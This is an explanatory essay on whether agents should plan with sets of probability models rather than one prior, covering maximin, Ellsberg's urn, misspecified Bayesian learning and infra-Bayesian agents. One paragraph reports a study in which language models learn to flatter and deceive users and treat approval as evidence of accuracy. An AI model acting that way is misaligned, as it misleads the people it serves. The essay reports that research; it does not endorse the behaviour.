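# Should advanced agents plan with sets of probability models rather than one prior?

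## What does it mean to plan with a set of probability models?

Planning under uncertainty means choosing what to do when the result of each action depends on facts the planner does not know. The standard approach in statistics, economics and artificial intelligence is Bayesian. The planner starts with a single probability distribution over the ways the world might be (its prior), revises it as evidence comes in, and picks the plan with the best average result. A rival approach starts with a set of distributions, called a credal set, and judges each plan by its results across the set, most often by its result under the least favourable distribution.

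A small gambling problem shows how planning with a set of models can differ from planning with one prior. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) designed it in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* to test an agent based on infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's theory of learning and choice, which generalises credal sets. A machine has two arms. One pays 1 unit on 70 per cent of pulls, and the other pays 1 unit on 30 per cent. In a safe world, these are the only payoffs. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also occasionally loses the agent 1,000 units. The agent does not know which world it is in.

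Their agent also had to learn which arm was which, but we assume here that it already knows, and that the trap, if there is one, springs on one pull in a hundred. The poor arm is then worth 0.3 per pull in either world. The rich arm is worth 0.7 in the safe world and 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 in the risky one. An agent that gives the risky world probability q values the rich arm at 0.7 − 10q, which is more than 0.3 as long as q is below 4 per cent. So an agent that starts at 1 per cent pulls the rich arm, and one that starts at 5 per cent pulls the poor arm. With a long record of similar machines, the agent could tell which figure was closer to the truth. Without one, both figures are guesses, and an agent that wrongly pulls the rich arm in the risky world loses an average of 9.6 units per pull compared with the poor arm. An agent that assigns no probabilities and considers only the worse of the two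 worlds pulls the poor arm. It never triggers the trap, but if the world is safe, it gives up 0.4 units on every pull.

Planning with a set of models might make an agent safer when its picture of the world is wrong, or it might leave the agent unable to decide, open to exploitation, or unable to keep to its own plans.

### One distribution or many

To compute an expected utility, the agent gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. A policy specifies what the agent does next for everything it might have seen so far. The usual model of choice over many steps is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the agent sees the state of the world, acts, and collects a reward, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. In a partially observable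 MDP, or POMDP, the agent gets signals about the state but does not see it directly. The gambling machine is a small POMDP because the agent can't see the most important fact, which is whether the machine is safe or risky.

The statistician Leonard Savage gave a serious argument for having just one prior. His theorem, published in 1954 and recounted in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026), shows that anyone whose preferences obey a short list of axioms acts as if they had exactly one probability distribution and one scale of utility, and maximised expected utility. An agent that plans with a set of probability models has to give up at least one of those axioms.

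A credal set C is a set of probability distributions that together represent what the agent believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee in which each member holds one sharp opinion. Each distribution p in C gives an option f an expected value, E<sub>p</sub>(f). The smallest of these values is the option's lower expectation and the largest is its upper expectation. If the agent's set covers every q from 1 to 50 per cent, the rich arm has a lower expectation of −4.3 and an upper expectation of 0.6, while the poor arm has 0.3 for both. The maximin rule picks the option with the highest lower expectation, which here is the poor arm. Some other rules would permit either arm.

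Theorists usually take the set to be closed and convex, so that it contains every mixture of its members. Including the mixtures doesn't change a plan's worst-case expected value, which is what maximin uses, because the expected value of a mixture lies between those of the models being mixed. There is therefore always a worst case at a corner of the set, and if the set has finitely many corners, a program needs to store only those.

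The simplest way to update the set on new evidence is prior-by-prior updating, which applies Bayes' rule to each member separately and drops any member that gave the evidence probability zero. Suppose the agent watches someone else pull the rich arm a hundred times, and notes only that the trap never springs. The member that began at 1 per cent falls to about 0.4 per cent, and the one that began at 50 per cent falls to about 27 per cent. The set has narrowed, but the agent would have to watch 317 clean pulls before its choice changed. A set that ran from 0 to 1 would not narrow at all, because Bayes' rule cannot change a probability of 0 or 1.

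### Ellsberg's urn

The classic case for planning with sets of probability models is an urn that the economist Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961 in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. In this version, which rearranges his colours, the urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are black, and the other sixty are red or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. One ball is drawn at random, and each of four bets pays 10 if the ball is one of that bet's winning colours and nothing otherwise. Utility equals the amount won.

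| Bet | Black | Red | Yellow | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Red | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.67 |
| Black or yellow | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.33 | 10 |
| Red or yellow | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 | 6.67 |

The credal set contains every distribution that gives black probability 1/3 and splits the remaining 2/3 between red and yellow. Its extreme points correspond to an urn with no red balls and an urn with sixty. A maximin agent ranks bets by their lowest expected payoff across these distributions. It therefore prefers black (3.33) to red (0), and "red or yellow" (6.67) to "black or yellow" (3.33). An agent that looked only at the worst draw would be indifferent among all four bets, because each of them can lose.

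No single prior yields both preferences. Let b, r and y be the probabilities of the three colours. An agent that maximises expected utility prefers black to red only if b > r. It prefers "red or yellow" to "black or yellow" only if r + y > b + y, which simplifies to r > b. Together, the two preferences violate Savage's sure-thing principle, by which a choice between two options should not depend on what they pay in cases where they pay the same. Yellow pays 0 under both options in the first pair and 10 under both in the second, so that difference should not change the agent's preference between black and red.

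Ellsberg put such questions to colleagues. Some, including the economist Paul Samuelson, stood by the axioms. Others, including Savage when Ellsberg last tested him, saw the contradiction and still wanted to keep their choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many subjects in later experiments choose as Ellsberg expected, but that some studies find the pattern rarer. It also reports that Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein attribute the pattern to a habit of suspecting that whoever offers the bet has rigged it, a suspicion that an agent with one prior can also have. How common the pattern is among people matters little for the design of an artificial agent, because the urn example shows that the two ways of planning differ and that the difference can appear in two simple choices.

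The use of sets of probabilities developed in philosophy, statistics and economics. From the 1970s, the philosopher Isaac Levi defended them as states of belief in their own right. He distinguished a person who has a sharp probability but cannot identify it precisely from a person who has no sharp probability. Only the second can defend the urn choices, since no sharp prior supports them, even one the person cannot identify. In a 1991 book, Peter Walley rebuilt much of statistics on lower expectations. In economics, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave maximin the kind of foundation Savage had given the single prior. They weakened his conditions on preferences and showed that a person who meets the weaker ones acts as if maximizing the lowest expected utility over a convex set of priors, which the preferences determine uniquely. The fields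 use different names for these sets. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, lists "credal sets" in philosophy, "imprecise probabilities" in statistics and "multiple priors" in economics.

### Why not put probabilities on the probabilities?

An obvious reply is to keep the many distributions but weight them. The urn has 61 possible contents, from no red balls to sixty. If the agent assigns each a probability, it has a hierarchical prior, which is a distribution over distributions. For a single choice by expected utility, this is equivalent to having one prior, even though it seems to describe ignorance more richly than an unweighted set does.

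Van Oosten and Wang (2026) show in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* that averaging an option's expected values across the models gives the same result as averaging the models first and taking one expected value. With equal weights on the 61 possible contents, the average urn has thirty red balls, red and black are both worth 3.33, and the agent is indifferent within each pair. If the weights favour contents with more red balls, it prefers red in the first pair and "red or yellow" in the second, and both preferences reverse if the weights favour contents with fewer. No weighting gives the maximin agent's choices. Ellsberg had already recognized that an agent that gives equal weight to all the reasonable distributions never violates Savage's axioms.

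The extra layer does matter for learning. Suppose somebody draws a red ball and puts it back. An agent with equal weights on the 61 possible contents raises its probability of red from 1/3 to about 0.45, while an agent that has counted thirty red balls stays at 1/3. Yet before the draw, both would have paid the same for a bet on red. Hill's complaint about the Bayesian account is that it can represent how much evidence supports a probability, but that amount doesn't affect the choice.

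The collapse depends on taking a plain average. In the smooth ambiguity model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed in 2005, the agent has a distribution over distributions but passes each model's expected utility through a curved function before averaging, so a high value under one model only partly offsets a low value under another. Suppose the function is the square root and the agent puts half the weight on "no red balls" and half on "sixty". The bet on red is then worth as much as a sure 1.67, below the 3.33 for black, and "black or yellow" is worth 6.22, below the 6.67 for "red or yellow". These are the maximin agent's preferences, so an agent can have a distribution over distributions and still be cautious about ambiguity.

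Researchers disagree about whether a set of probability models or a single distribution is more arbitrary. *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (2023) responds to a critic who considers credal sets arbitrary and prefers hierarchical models. It argues that hierarchical models inherit a problem with uniform priors, which treat ignorance as knowledge of equal chances, and that the single distribution they produce cannot show how much the agent does not know. That seems right, but the bounds of a set can be arbitrary too. In the urn example the setup determines the bounds, whereas the gambling machine's range of "1 to 50 per cent" was as much an invention as any prior.

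The width of the set raises another problem, which Hill illustrates with an urn. The agent knows only that its balls are black or white. If the set allows every probability of black from 0 to 1, maximin ranks a bet on black from this urn below the same bet on an urn where one ball in a hundred is black. Hardly anybody wants to be that cautious. Narrowing the set to between 0.4 and 0.6 avoids this result, but then an observer can't tell whether the agent knows something about the urn or is just less averse to uncertainty.

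### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

Bradley points out in *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making* that economists often say "risk" when the probabilities are known and "uncertainty" when they are not, while physicists call the first "uncertainty" and the second "ambiguity". Formenti uses a clearer scheme from Lars Peter Hansen and Massimo Marinacci. Risk is uncertainty about outcomes under one fully specified distribution. Ambiguity is uncertainty about which distribution in a set is correct, assuming one of them is. Misspecification is the possibility that no distribution in the set is correct.

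In the urn, a bet on black involves risk, while a bet on red involves ambiguity. The credal set would be misspecified if whoever filled the urn had miscounted and only twenty of the balls were black, because no distribution in the set would fit the urn. The bet on black would then have an expected value of 2.22 rather than the "guaranteed" 3.33, and the maximin calculation would not reveal the error.

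A credal set by itself deals with ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about which model in the set is right. People often recommend credal sets as protection against wrong models, but a set helps with that only so far as somebody has drawn it wide enough to include the truth or something close to it. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* that the plain maximin rule is neutral towards misspecification, so an agent that uses it behaves as though it had no worry that all its models are wrong. Their example is a policy maker with several rival climate models, each a simplification. They propose that such a person should also consider distributions outside the set, with a penalty that grows with the distance from it. A lower penalty represents a greater fear of misspecification, and an infinite penalty turns the rule back into maximin.

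### Two hopes and three fears

One hope for planning with sets is that it will limit how badly the agent does in expectation, without anyone having to pick the right prior. If the true distribution is anywhere in the set, the agent's expected result is at least the lower expectation of its chosen policy. The drawback is that the agent can give up expected gains, as the cautious gambler did in the safe world.

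The other, more ambitious hope is that sets will let an agent learn and plan without a hypothesis that fully describes its world. As Aryal and colleagues stress, the usual guarantees for Bayesian learners assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. An agent can hardly expect that when it is itself part of the world, alongside other systems as complicated as it is. But a set can express a partial description, such as "this arm pays out between 40 and 80 per cent of the time, by whatever mechanism". Such a description can be true of a world far too complicated for the agent to model, and the agent might be able to learn from it and plan with it.

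Planning with a set of models also raises three worries. The agent may be unable to decide when the models in its set disagree. A clever opponent may lead it through a series of bets, each acceptable or at least not forbidden, that leaves it worse off whatever happens. And it may make a plan, receive exactly the information it expected, and then no longer want to carry the plan out. Hill calls arguments of this kind, about choices made over time, the main battleground between Bayesians and their critics. Which worries apply depends on the agent's decision rule. Maximin ranks every pair of options, so it avoids indecision, but it violates the sure-thing principle. An agent that prefers one option to another only when every model in its set agrees satisfies that principle, but it often has no preference between the options.

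## How does an agent with one prior go wrong when its world model is wrong?

A Bayesian agent learns to predict well if realizability holds, meaning that its prior gives positive weight to the true hypothesis. Suppose the prior is a weighted list of hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to every possible history of observations, and the true one has weight w. The agent's probability for a history is the weighted sum over the list, so it is at least w times the probability under the true hypothesis, however long the history is. If w is one in a thousand, the agent never assigns the actual history less than a thousandth of its true probability. Because this limit on the total shortfall doesn't grow with the number of forecasts, the average shortfall per forecast shrinks toward zero, and the agent's forecasts approach the true ones.

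A prior has a grain of truth if it gives the truth any positive weight. The agent's predictions then converge to the true probabilities, which is called merging of opinions, after a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. Gelb, in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, notes that the theorem covers only what the agent sees under the policy it follows. In a bandit problem, for example, an agent that never pulls an arm can stay wrong about that arm forever.

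An older result by Joseph Doob seems to require weaker assumptions, but it offers little reassurance. As Shalizi (2009) recounts in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, Doob showed that under mild conditions a Bayesian learner fails to find the truth only on histories to which its own prior gives probability zero. When the hypotheses form a continuum, however, the truth usually has prior probability zero as well.

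### When every hypothesis is wrong

Even when the prior lacks a grain of truth, Bayes' rule favours the hypotheses that predict best, as measured by relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution P and a model Q, this is D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)), the average amount by which the log probability under P exceeds that under Q when outcomes are drawn from P. In the 1960s Robert Berk proved, under fairly strong restrictions, that for independent draws from one fixed source the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest relative entropy from the truth. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* extends the result to much richer families of models. Shalizi extends it to data with complicated dependencies, but his conditions tie the prior to the process that generates the data. He could find no condition on the prior alone that guarantees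 convergence.

The model closest to the truth in relative entropy is not necessarily the best one to act on. In the risky version of the gambling machine, for example, an agent might have two models of the rich arm, both wrong.

| Rich arm | Truth | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 1 | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Pays nothing | 29% | 29.98% | 49% |
| Loses 1,000 | 1% | 0.02% | 1% |
| Expected value per pull | −9.3 | 0.5 | −9.5 |
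| Relative entropy from the truth | 0 | 0.029 | 0.083 |

Model A is right about the ordinary payouts but makes the trap fifty times too rare, while Model B is exactly right about the trap but wrong about the ordinary payouts. A predicts better overall because ordinary payouts are much more common than traps. If the agent starts with even odds on the two models and watches someone else pull the arm a thousand times, it will see about ten traps. Each trap multiplies the odds for B by fifty, but the other 990 pulls outweigh them, leaving odds of around 10<sup>23</sup> to 1 in favour of A. The agent then starts pulling the arm itself, expecting to earn 0.5 per pull, and loses an average of 9.3. The poor arm would have paid 0.3. Lanzani (2025) makes the general point in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* that an agent that maximises expected utility over wrong models can earn less in the long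 run than a safe option would have paid.

Sometimes the posterior never reaches the closest model, or takes far too long to get there. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives a simple example. A fair coin flip determines how each data point is generated. On heads, x falls anywhere between −1 and 1 and y is random noise around zero. On tails, both are exactly zero. The learner considers polynomial curves of many degrees and wrongly assumes that the noise is equally large everywhere. The best curve available is the flat line y = 0, and the prior gives it substantial weight. Yet as data accumulate, the posterior moves towards more and more complicated curves, which predict badly. The points exactly at zero cause this, even though they look easy to learn from.

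An agent that acts has a further problem, because its actions determine the data it gets. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) points out that Berk's theorem describes such an agent's beliefs if its behaviour settles down, but does not establish whether it will. The agent may also settle on a bad action that produces data favouring a false model, which in turn recommends the same action. In *Epistemic Traps* (2026), Xu, Qu and colleagues apply this idea to language models. A chatbot that cannot tell approval from accuracy flatters its users, wins their approval, and treats that approval as evidence that the flattery was accurate. In experiments on six model families, they report patterns of flattery and deception that match their predictions, including stable bad behaviour that larger rewards for good behaviour did not remove. These results show that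 the theory fits, but they are weaker evidence that misspecified learning is the cause, since other mechanisms might produce the same patterns.

### Two coins that break the rules

Gelb uses two coin sequences to show how much the kind of error matters. The agent assumes that the flips are independent, that the coin has some fixed bias, and that all biases are equally likely. After h heads in n flips, it assigns probability (h + 1)/(n + 2) to heads on the next flip. This is Laplace's rule of succession.

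In the first case, the coin alternates strictly between tails and heads. No fixed bias describes this, so the prior is misspecified. The forecast still converges to 1/2. Someone who knew the pattern could predict far better, but 1/2 matches the long-run frequency, and an agent that treats heads and tails as equally likely on each flip won't be badly surprised.

Now suppose the coin gives one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on, with each block twice as long as the one before. At the end of each block, the agent gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that won't appear in the next block. After 31 flips, for example, it has seen 21 heads, and its probability of heads is 22/33. The next 32 flips are all tails, and the agent still considers heads more likely for the first eleven of them. More evidence makes this worse. After 1,023 flips, the agent is about 95 per cent sure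 that the coin's probability of tails is between 0.64 and 0.70, but the next 1,024 flips are all heads.

If the agent bet at even odds on its favoured side of every flip, it would win about two bets in three, because its forecast catches up within each block. But if a bookmaker could choose when to offer bets and did so only near the start of each block, the agent would lose every one.

The running frequency of heads swings between 1/3 and 2/3 forever, so the posterior has no single closest bias to converge to. Kosoy says on the podcast AXRP that the known guarantees for misspecified Bayesians require the environment to be ergodic, meaning roughly that it converges to a stable statistical pattern. She adds that physical systems do eventually reach equilibrium, but that the interesting things happen before then.

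### Why an advanced agent cannot count on realizability

One argument is that an agent has to compute with all its hypotheses, so each must take less computation to run than the agent does. None of them can then fully model the agent, or a world that contains it. A second argument comes from *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, which proves that for every computable predictor there is a computable sequence it cannot predict. Each term of that sequence is the opposite of what the predictor forecasts from the earlier terms.

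A reader of Gelb's essay objected that an agent need not simulate something to learn about it. Suppose the agent must learn whether a hidden function returns the size of a network's largest fully connected group or the size of its largest group with no internal connections. Both are very hard to compute in general. But the agent can submit a network of n points in which every point is connected to every other. The first function returns n and the second returns 1, so a single query identifies the function. The reply was that such cases are rare and contrived, and that nobody could write down a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe. The objection shows that complexity alone doesn't make learning impossible, but it doesn't show that realizability holds for an agent in the open world.

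Other agents make the world harder to model, because they may be modelling the agent while it models them. Aryal and colleagues mention self-driving cars whose style human drivers learn to anticipate. Game theorists have worked on this since 1993, when Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed the grain-of-truth problem of finding a reasonably large class of strategies that also contains the best responses of Bayesian players who expect others to use strategies from that class. For a long time the main results were impossibility proofs. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives a general solution. Its players consult a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle, and that answers at random where a definite answer would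 contradict itself. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other if they differ, players who care mostly about the next round end up choosing heads or tails with nearly equal probability.

So realizability is coherent among agents that model each other, but the oracle is only limit-computable. A program can produce better and better approximations to it but can never compute how good the current one is.

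### A questioner who knows the answers

Gelb's central example puts a single-prior agent, Bob, against a powerful predictor called Omega. There are two yes-or-no questions, and the four possible pairs of answers are equally likely. Omega can predict both the answers and how Bob would bet, and it chooses which question to ask. Bob can then bet yes, bet no or decline. A correct bet pays 1.1 and a wrong one loses 1.

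Each question looks like a fair coin to Bob, so he values a bet at 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 and takes it. Suppose he would bet on yes for either question. If both answers are yes, he wins 1.1 whichever question Omega asks. In the other three cases, Omega asks a question whose answer is no, and Bob loses 1. His expected result is 0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475 per round, and it is the same for every other fixed way of betting. Gelb calls this a Dutch book, which normally means a set of bets that loses whatever happens. But Bob wins a quarter of the rounds, so his loss is certain only in the long run.

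Bob can still lose even if he suspects that Omega prefers questions whose answer is no. He then bets no, and Omega, which predicted this, asks a question whose answer is yes. Whatever single distribution Bob holds over answers and questions, one side of the bet has a probability of at least 1/2, so it looks to him to be worth at least 0.05. This assumes only that his bet has no bearing on which question he faces.

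Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian agent in the example, holds a credal set containing every distribution in which the four pairs of answers are equally likely, with any rule for how Omega picks the question. In one of these distributions, Omega asks a question whose answer is no whenever there is one, so saying yes to both has a lower expectation of −0.475. Each of the other three betting plans has its own bad distribution in the set. Declining is worth 0 under every distribution, so she declines.

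That answer depends on Ingrid having no private coin. If she could bet by flipping a coin that Omega could not predict, she would win half the time whichever question came up. Her lower expectation would be 0.05, so under the maximin rule she would bet. Appel and Kosoy, writing as Diffractor and Vanessa in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, deliberately rule this out, arguing that an agent inside the world should not assume it has a source of random bits that nothing else can read. A private coin would protect Bob just as well, but by his own calculation flipping it is never better than betting on the likelier side.

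### Repairs that keep a single prior

Widening the agent's class of hypotheses works well for the doubling coin. An agent that gave the doubling pattern a prior probability of one in a thousand, and divided the rest among fixed biases, would be 98 per cent sure of the pattern after 15 flips. The widest prior of this kind, described in *Solomonoff induction* (2026), mixes all computable probability measures and converges on the truth whenever the truth is one of them. But no program can run that mixture exactly, and for any predictor that a program can run, there is a sequence that does the opposite of its forecasts.

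The interviewer on AXRP asked Kosoy why an agent shouldn't keep the contents of the credal set and average over them. Kosoy answered that an average always makes definite predictions, even about matters the set leaves open. Model B shows why this can hurt. It was right about the trap, but Bayes' rule discarded it for being wrong about the payouts. A hypothesis consisting of the set of all models in which the trap springs on one pull in a hundred, with any pattern of payouts, could not have been discarded for that reason. However, a third model with both figures right would also have solved the problem, if someone had thought to include it.

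Bob could instead add the hypothesis that Omega asks whichever question he would get wrong. If he gives it probability s, and otherwise thinks that Omega picks at random, betting is worth 0.05 − 0.525s, which is negative once s exceeds about 9.5 per cent. So Bob can have a single prior and still decline, provided he counts his own bet as evidence about the question he has been asked. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives an example, the Adversarial Offer, in which a buyer who doesn't count his choice as evidence loses money. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each and has put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take. Her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time, so any box the buyer takes is worth 75 cents on average. Suppose two buyers each have a single prior. One is an evidential decision theorist, who considers what each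 choice would indicate, and he buys nothing. The other is a causal decision theorist, who considers only what each choice would bring about. He reasons that the money is already in place and that at least one box must have an even chance or better of holding $3. He buys that box, expecting to gain at least 50 cents, and loses 25 cents on average.

A causal agent can also avoid the problem by settling its whole policy before Omega looks. The policy then influences the question, so declining is the better choice on causal grounds too. This doesn't work in the Adversarial Offer, because the seller made her prediction before the buyer had anything to decide. Oesterheld and Conitzer also suggest a set of distributions with a worst-case rule, under which the causal buyer declines.

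*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) raises the question of whether anybody could set up such an offer but doesn't settle it. It seems possible when the agent is software, since a seller who has the source code of a deterministic program can run it. Humans are vulnerable too. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61 per cent more often than it lost.

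Bob can also learn from repeated losses, as long as his prior includes the right hypothesis. Each loss multiplies the odds of the adversarial hypothesis by 1.5 and each win halves them. If he starts at s = 1 per cent, he will typically stop betting after about twenty rounds, having lost nine or ten units. If Omega plays fair for the first fifty rounds, the odds fall by a factor of about 1,300, and he needs about 55 extra losing rounds to make that up. If his prior doesn't include the hypothesis, he never stops betting. He notices that the answer is usually no and switches to betting no, then notices that the answer is now usually yes, and he loses 0.475 per round throughout.

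Tempering the posterior is a more technical fix. Grünwald and van Ommen raise the likelihood in Bayes' rule to a power η between 0 and 1, so that the data count for less, and choose η by how well the resulting forecasts perform. In their regression problem an η of about 0.4 restores good predictions, and the method does little harm when the model is right. Tempering helps when the posterior fails to concentrate where it should, but on the gambling machine the posterior does concentrate, on model A. With η at 0.4, the odds for model A after a thousand pulls fall from 10<sup>23</sup> to 1 to about two billion to 1, and the agent still pulls the arm. Tempering doesn't help Bob either, because a tempered belief is still a single distribution that favours one side of the bet.

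Lanzani's own proposal goes further and gives up pure expected utility. The agent keeps its prior over models and updates it as usual, but it values an action under each model q at the minimum, over distributions p, of E<sub>p</sub>(u) + D(p‖q)/λ, and then averages these values. A larger λ makes the agent more cautious about errors in the model, and λ rises when the models fit past data poorly. For an agent that has settled on model A, raising λ from 0.001 to 0.002 cuts the value of the rich arm from 0.36 to 0.06 and leaves the poor arm at 0.30, so the agent switches to the poor arm. Lanzani proves that, within this family of rules, only tying λ to a standard statistical test of fit guarantees both at least the safe payoff when every model is wrong and no long-run regret against the best action when one of them is right. However, such an agent may alternate between safe and risky actions,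 because the safe action produces data that its models fit well, which lowers λ until the agent tries the risky action again. The formula also only reweights outcomes that the model allows, so the agent ignores any trap to which every model gives probability zero.

Ingrid's credal set protects her in the two-question example because whoever wrote it allowed for a link between the question asked and its answer. With a narrower set, in which Omega picks the question with a coin of unknown bias and ignores the answers, every distribution makes a bet worth 0.05, so she bets and loses 0.475 per round, just as Bob does. A better prior could protect Bob too, but writing it would take more foresight. A prior that links question and answer in one definite way only tells him which side to take. To decline, he has to believe that the link depends on his own bet. Ingrid needs only to allow that there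 may be some link, of whatever kind. That is an advantage when nobody can say how the other party chooses, but she forgoes 0.05 per round whenever the questioner is picking at random.

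## Which rules turn a set of models into a choice?

Ingrid declined Omega's bets because she applied the maximin rule to her credal set. An agent with the same set but a different rule might have bet, since under every distribution in the set, some way of betting is worth at least 0.05.

A simpler example, adapted from *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, shows how the main rules differ. The world is in state 1 or state 2, and the agent's actions don't affect which. The credal set C contains every distribution that gives state 1 a probability p between 0.2 and 0.8. Option A yields 100 units of utility in state 1, option B yields 90 in state 2, and each yields nothing otherwise. The safe option, S, always yields 25.

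| Option | State 1 | State 2 | Expected value at p = 0.2 | Expected value at p = 0.8 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 52 |
| B | 0 | 90 | 72 | 18 | 62 |
| S | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 55 |

An option's expected value is linear in p, so its lower and upper expectations are at the ends of p's range.

### Rules that rank the options

The maximin rule picks the option f with the largest min<sub>p∈C</sub> E<sub>p</sub>(f). The three lower expectations are 20, 18 and 25, so the agent takes S, even though A is better than S for every p above 0.25, which is more than nine-tenths of the range.

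The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a less pessimistic rule in 1951. The agent scores each option by α min<sub>p∈C</sub> E<sub>p</sub>(f) + (1 − α) max<sub>p∈C</sub> E<sub>p</sub>(f), where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures its pessimism. At α = 1 this is maximin. Here A scores 80 − 60α, B scores 72 − 54α, and S scores 25. A beats B at every α and beats S whenever α is below 11/12, so the agent chooses the safe option, S, only if it is almost completely pessimistic. A designer cannot determine what α should be from evidence about the two states.

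Minimax regret, which Savage discussed in his 1954 book, picks the option with the smallest worst-case regret. The regret of f under p is the gap between its expected value and that of the best available option under the same p, so the rule picks the f that minimizes max<sub>p∈C</sub> [max<sub>g</sub> E<sub>p</sub>(g) − E<sub>p</sub>(f)]. If p is 0.2, A is worth 52 less than B. If p is 0.8, A is worth 55 more than S and 62 more than B. A has the smallest worst-case regret, so the agent takes A.

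The problem with this benchmark is that it depends on which options are available. Suppose we add a fourth option that pays 120 in state 2 and loses 50 in state 1. At p = 0.2 its expected value is 86, which raises the largest regret of A to 66 and that of S to 61, while B stays at 62. The agent now switches from A to S, even though it would not choose the new option, whose largest regret is 96. Maximin avoids this problem because, as Schervish and colleagues point out, it scores each option without reference to the others.

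### Rules that only eliminate options

Other rules sort the options into permitted and forbidden, and may permit several. Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits f if, for at least one p in C, E<sub>p</sub>(f) ≥ E<sub>p</sub>(g) for every available g. In the example, A is best when p is at least 9/19 (about 0.474), and B is best when p is at most 9/19. At p = 9/19, both are worth 47.4, so S is never best. E-admissibility therefore permits A and B and forbids S.

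Maximality, the rule Walley favoured, forbids f only if a single alternative g has E<sub>p</sub>(g) > E<sub>p</sub>(f) for every p in C. A does not beat S at p = 0.2, and B does not beat S at p = 0.8, so maximality permits S as well as A and B.

Maximin thus selects the only option that E-admissibility forbids. Ingrid was in the same position. Declining was not the best choice under any distribution in her set, so an agent that followed E-admissibility would have bet with Omega.

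Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, proves that every E-admissible option is maximal, that E-admissibility and maximality agree when there are only two options, and that a maximin choice is always maximal but need not be E-admissible. E-admissibility and maximality permit fewer options as the credal set narrows, whereas maximin usually selects just one even when the agent is completely ignorant. In a finite problem with n options, checking maximality by brute force takes n² − n linear programs, one for each comparison, while n somewhat larger linear programs are enough to find the E-admissible options.

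### What a lottery changes

If the agent can randomise, it can choose A with probability 9/19 and B with probability 10/19. This lottery has an expected payoff of 900/19, or about 47.4, in both states, so its value doesn't depend on p. It beats S by more than 22 units in either state, so a maximin agent chooses the lottery instead of S. S is no longer maximal either, because a single alternative now beats it under every p.

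Troffaes gives a similar example with six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28 and 70 per cent. Maximin picks a sure 2.35, but a lottery over two of the other bets has an expected payoff of 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails. He suggests that the sure 2.35 perhaps should not count as optimal, even though maximality permits it when lotteries are unavailable. If the agent can use any lottery over the options, and its credal set is closed and convex, E-admissibility and maximality permit the same choices. An agent using minimax regret also gains from randomising, since a lottery that picks A with a probability of about 54 per cent cuts the largest regret from 52 to about 28.

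All this assumes that Nature, the imagined opponent who picks the worst distribution for the agent, cannot see the lottery's outcome. If it could, it would set p at 0.2 whenever the agent drew A and at 0.8 whenever the agent drew B, and the lottery would be worth about 19, less than S. Likewise, Ingrid's private coin helped her only if Omega could not predict it.

### Is maximin a prior in disguise?

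An agent that plans for the worst can look like a Bayesian with a gloomy prior. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann first proved for two-player games in 1928, gives some support to this suspicion. With finitely many states and options, a closed and convex C, and λ standing for any lottery over the options, a version of the theorem gives

max<sub>λ</sub> min<sub>p∈C</sub> E<sub>p</sub>(λ) = min<sub>p∈C</sub> max<sub>λ</sub> E<sub>p</sub>(λ).

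On the left, the agent commits to a lottery and Nature replies with the worst p. On the right, Nature commits to a p and the agent replies with its best choice. The p that solves the right-hand side is the least favourable prior, meaning the one under which even the agent's best choice is worth least. In the example, the best reply to p is worth 100p or 90(1 − p), whichever is larger. That value is lowest where the two are equal, at p = 9/19, and it is then 47.4, exactly what the lottery guarantees. So the maximin lottery is also an optimal choice for a Bayesian whose prior for state 1 is 9/19. (The fraction turns up twice only because of how these payoffs are arranged. In general the lottery and the prior have different numbers.)

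But that Bayesian has no reason to prefer the lottery, because at p = 9/19, A, B and every lottery between them are worth the same. It could equally choose A, which is worth only 20 if p is really 0.2. The least favourable prior therefore allows the maximin choice but doesn't require it.

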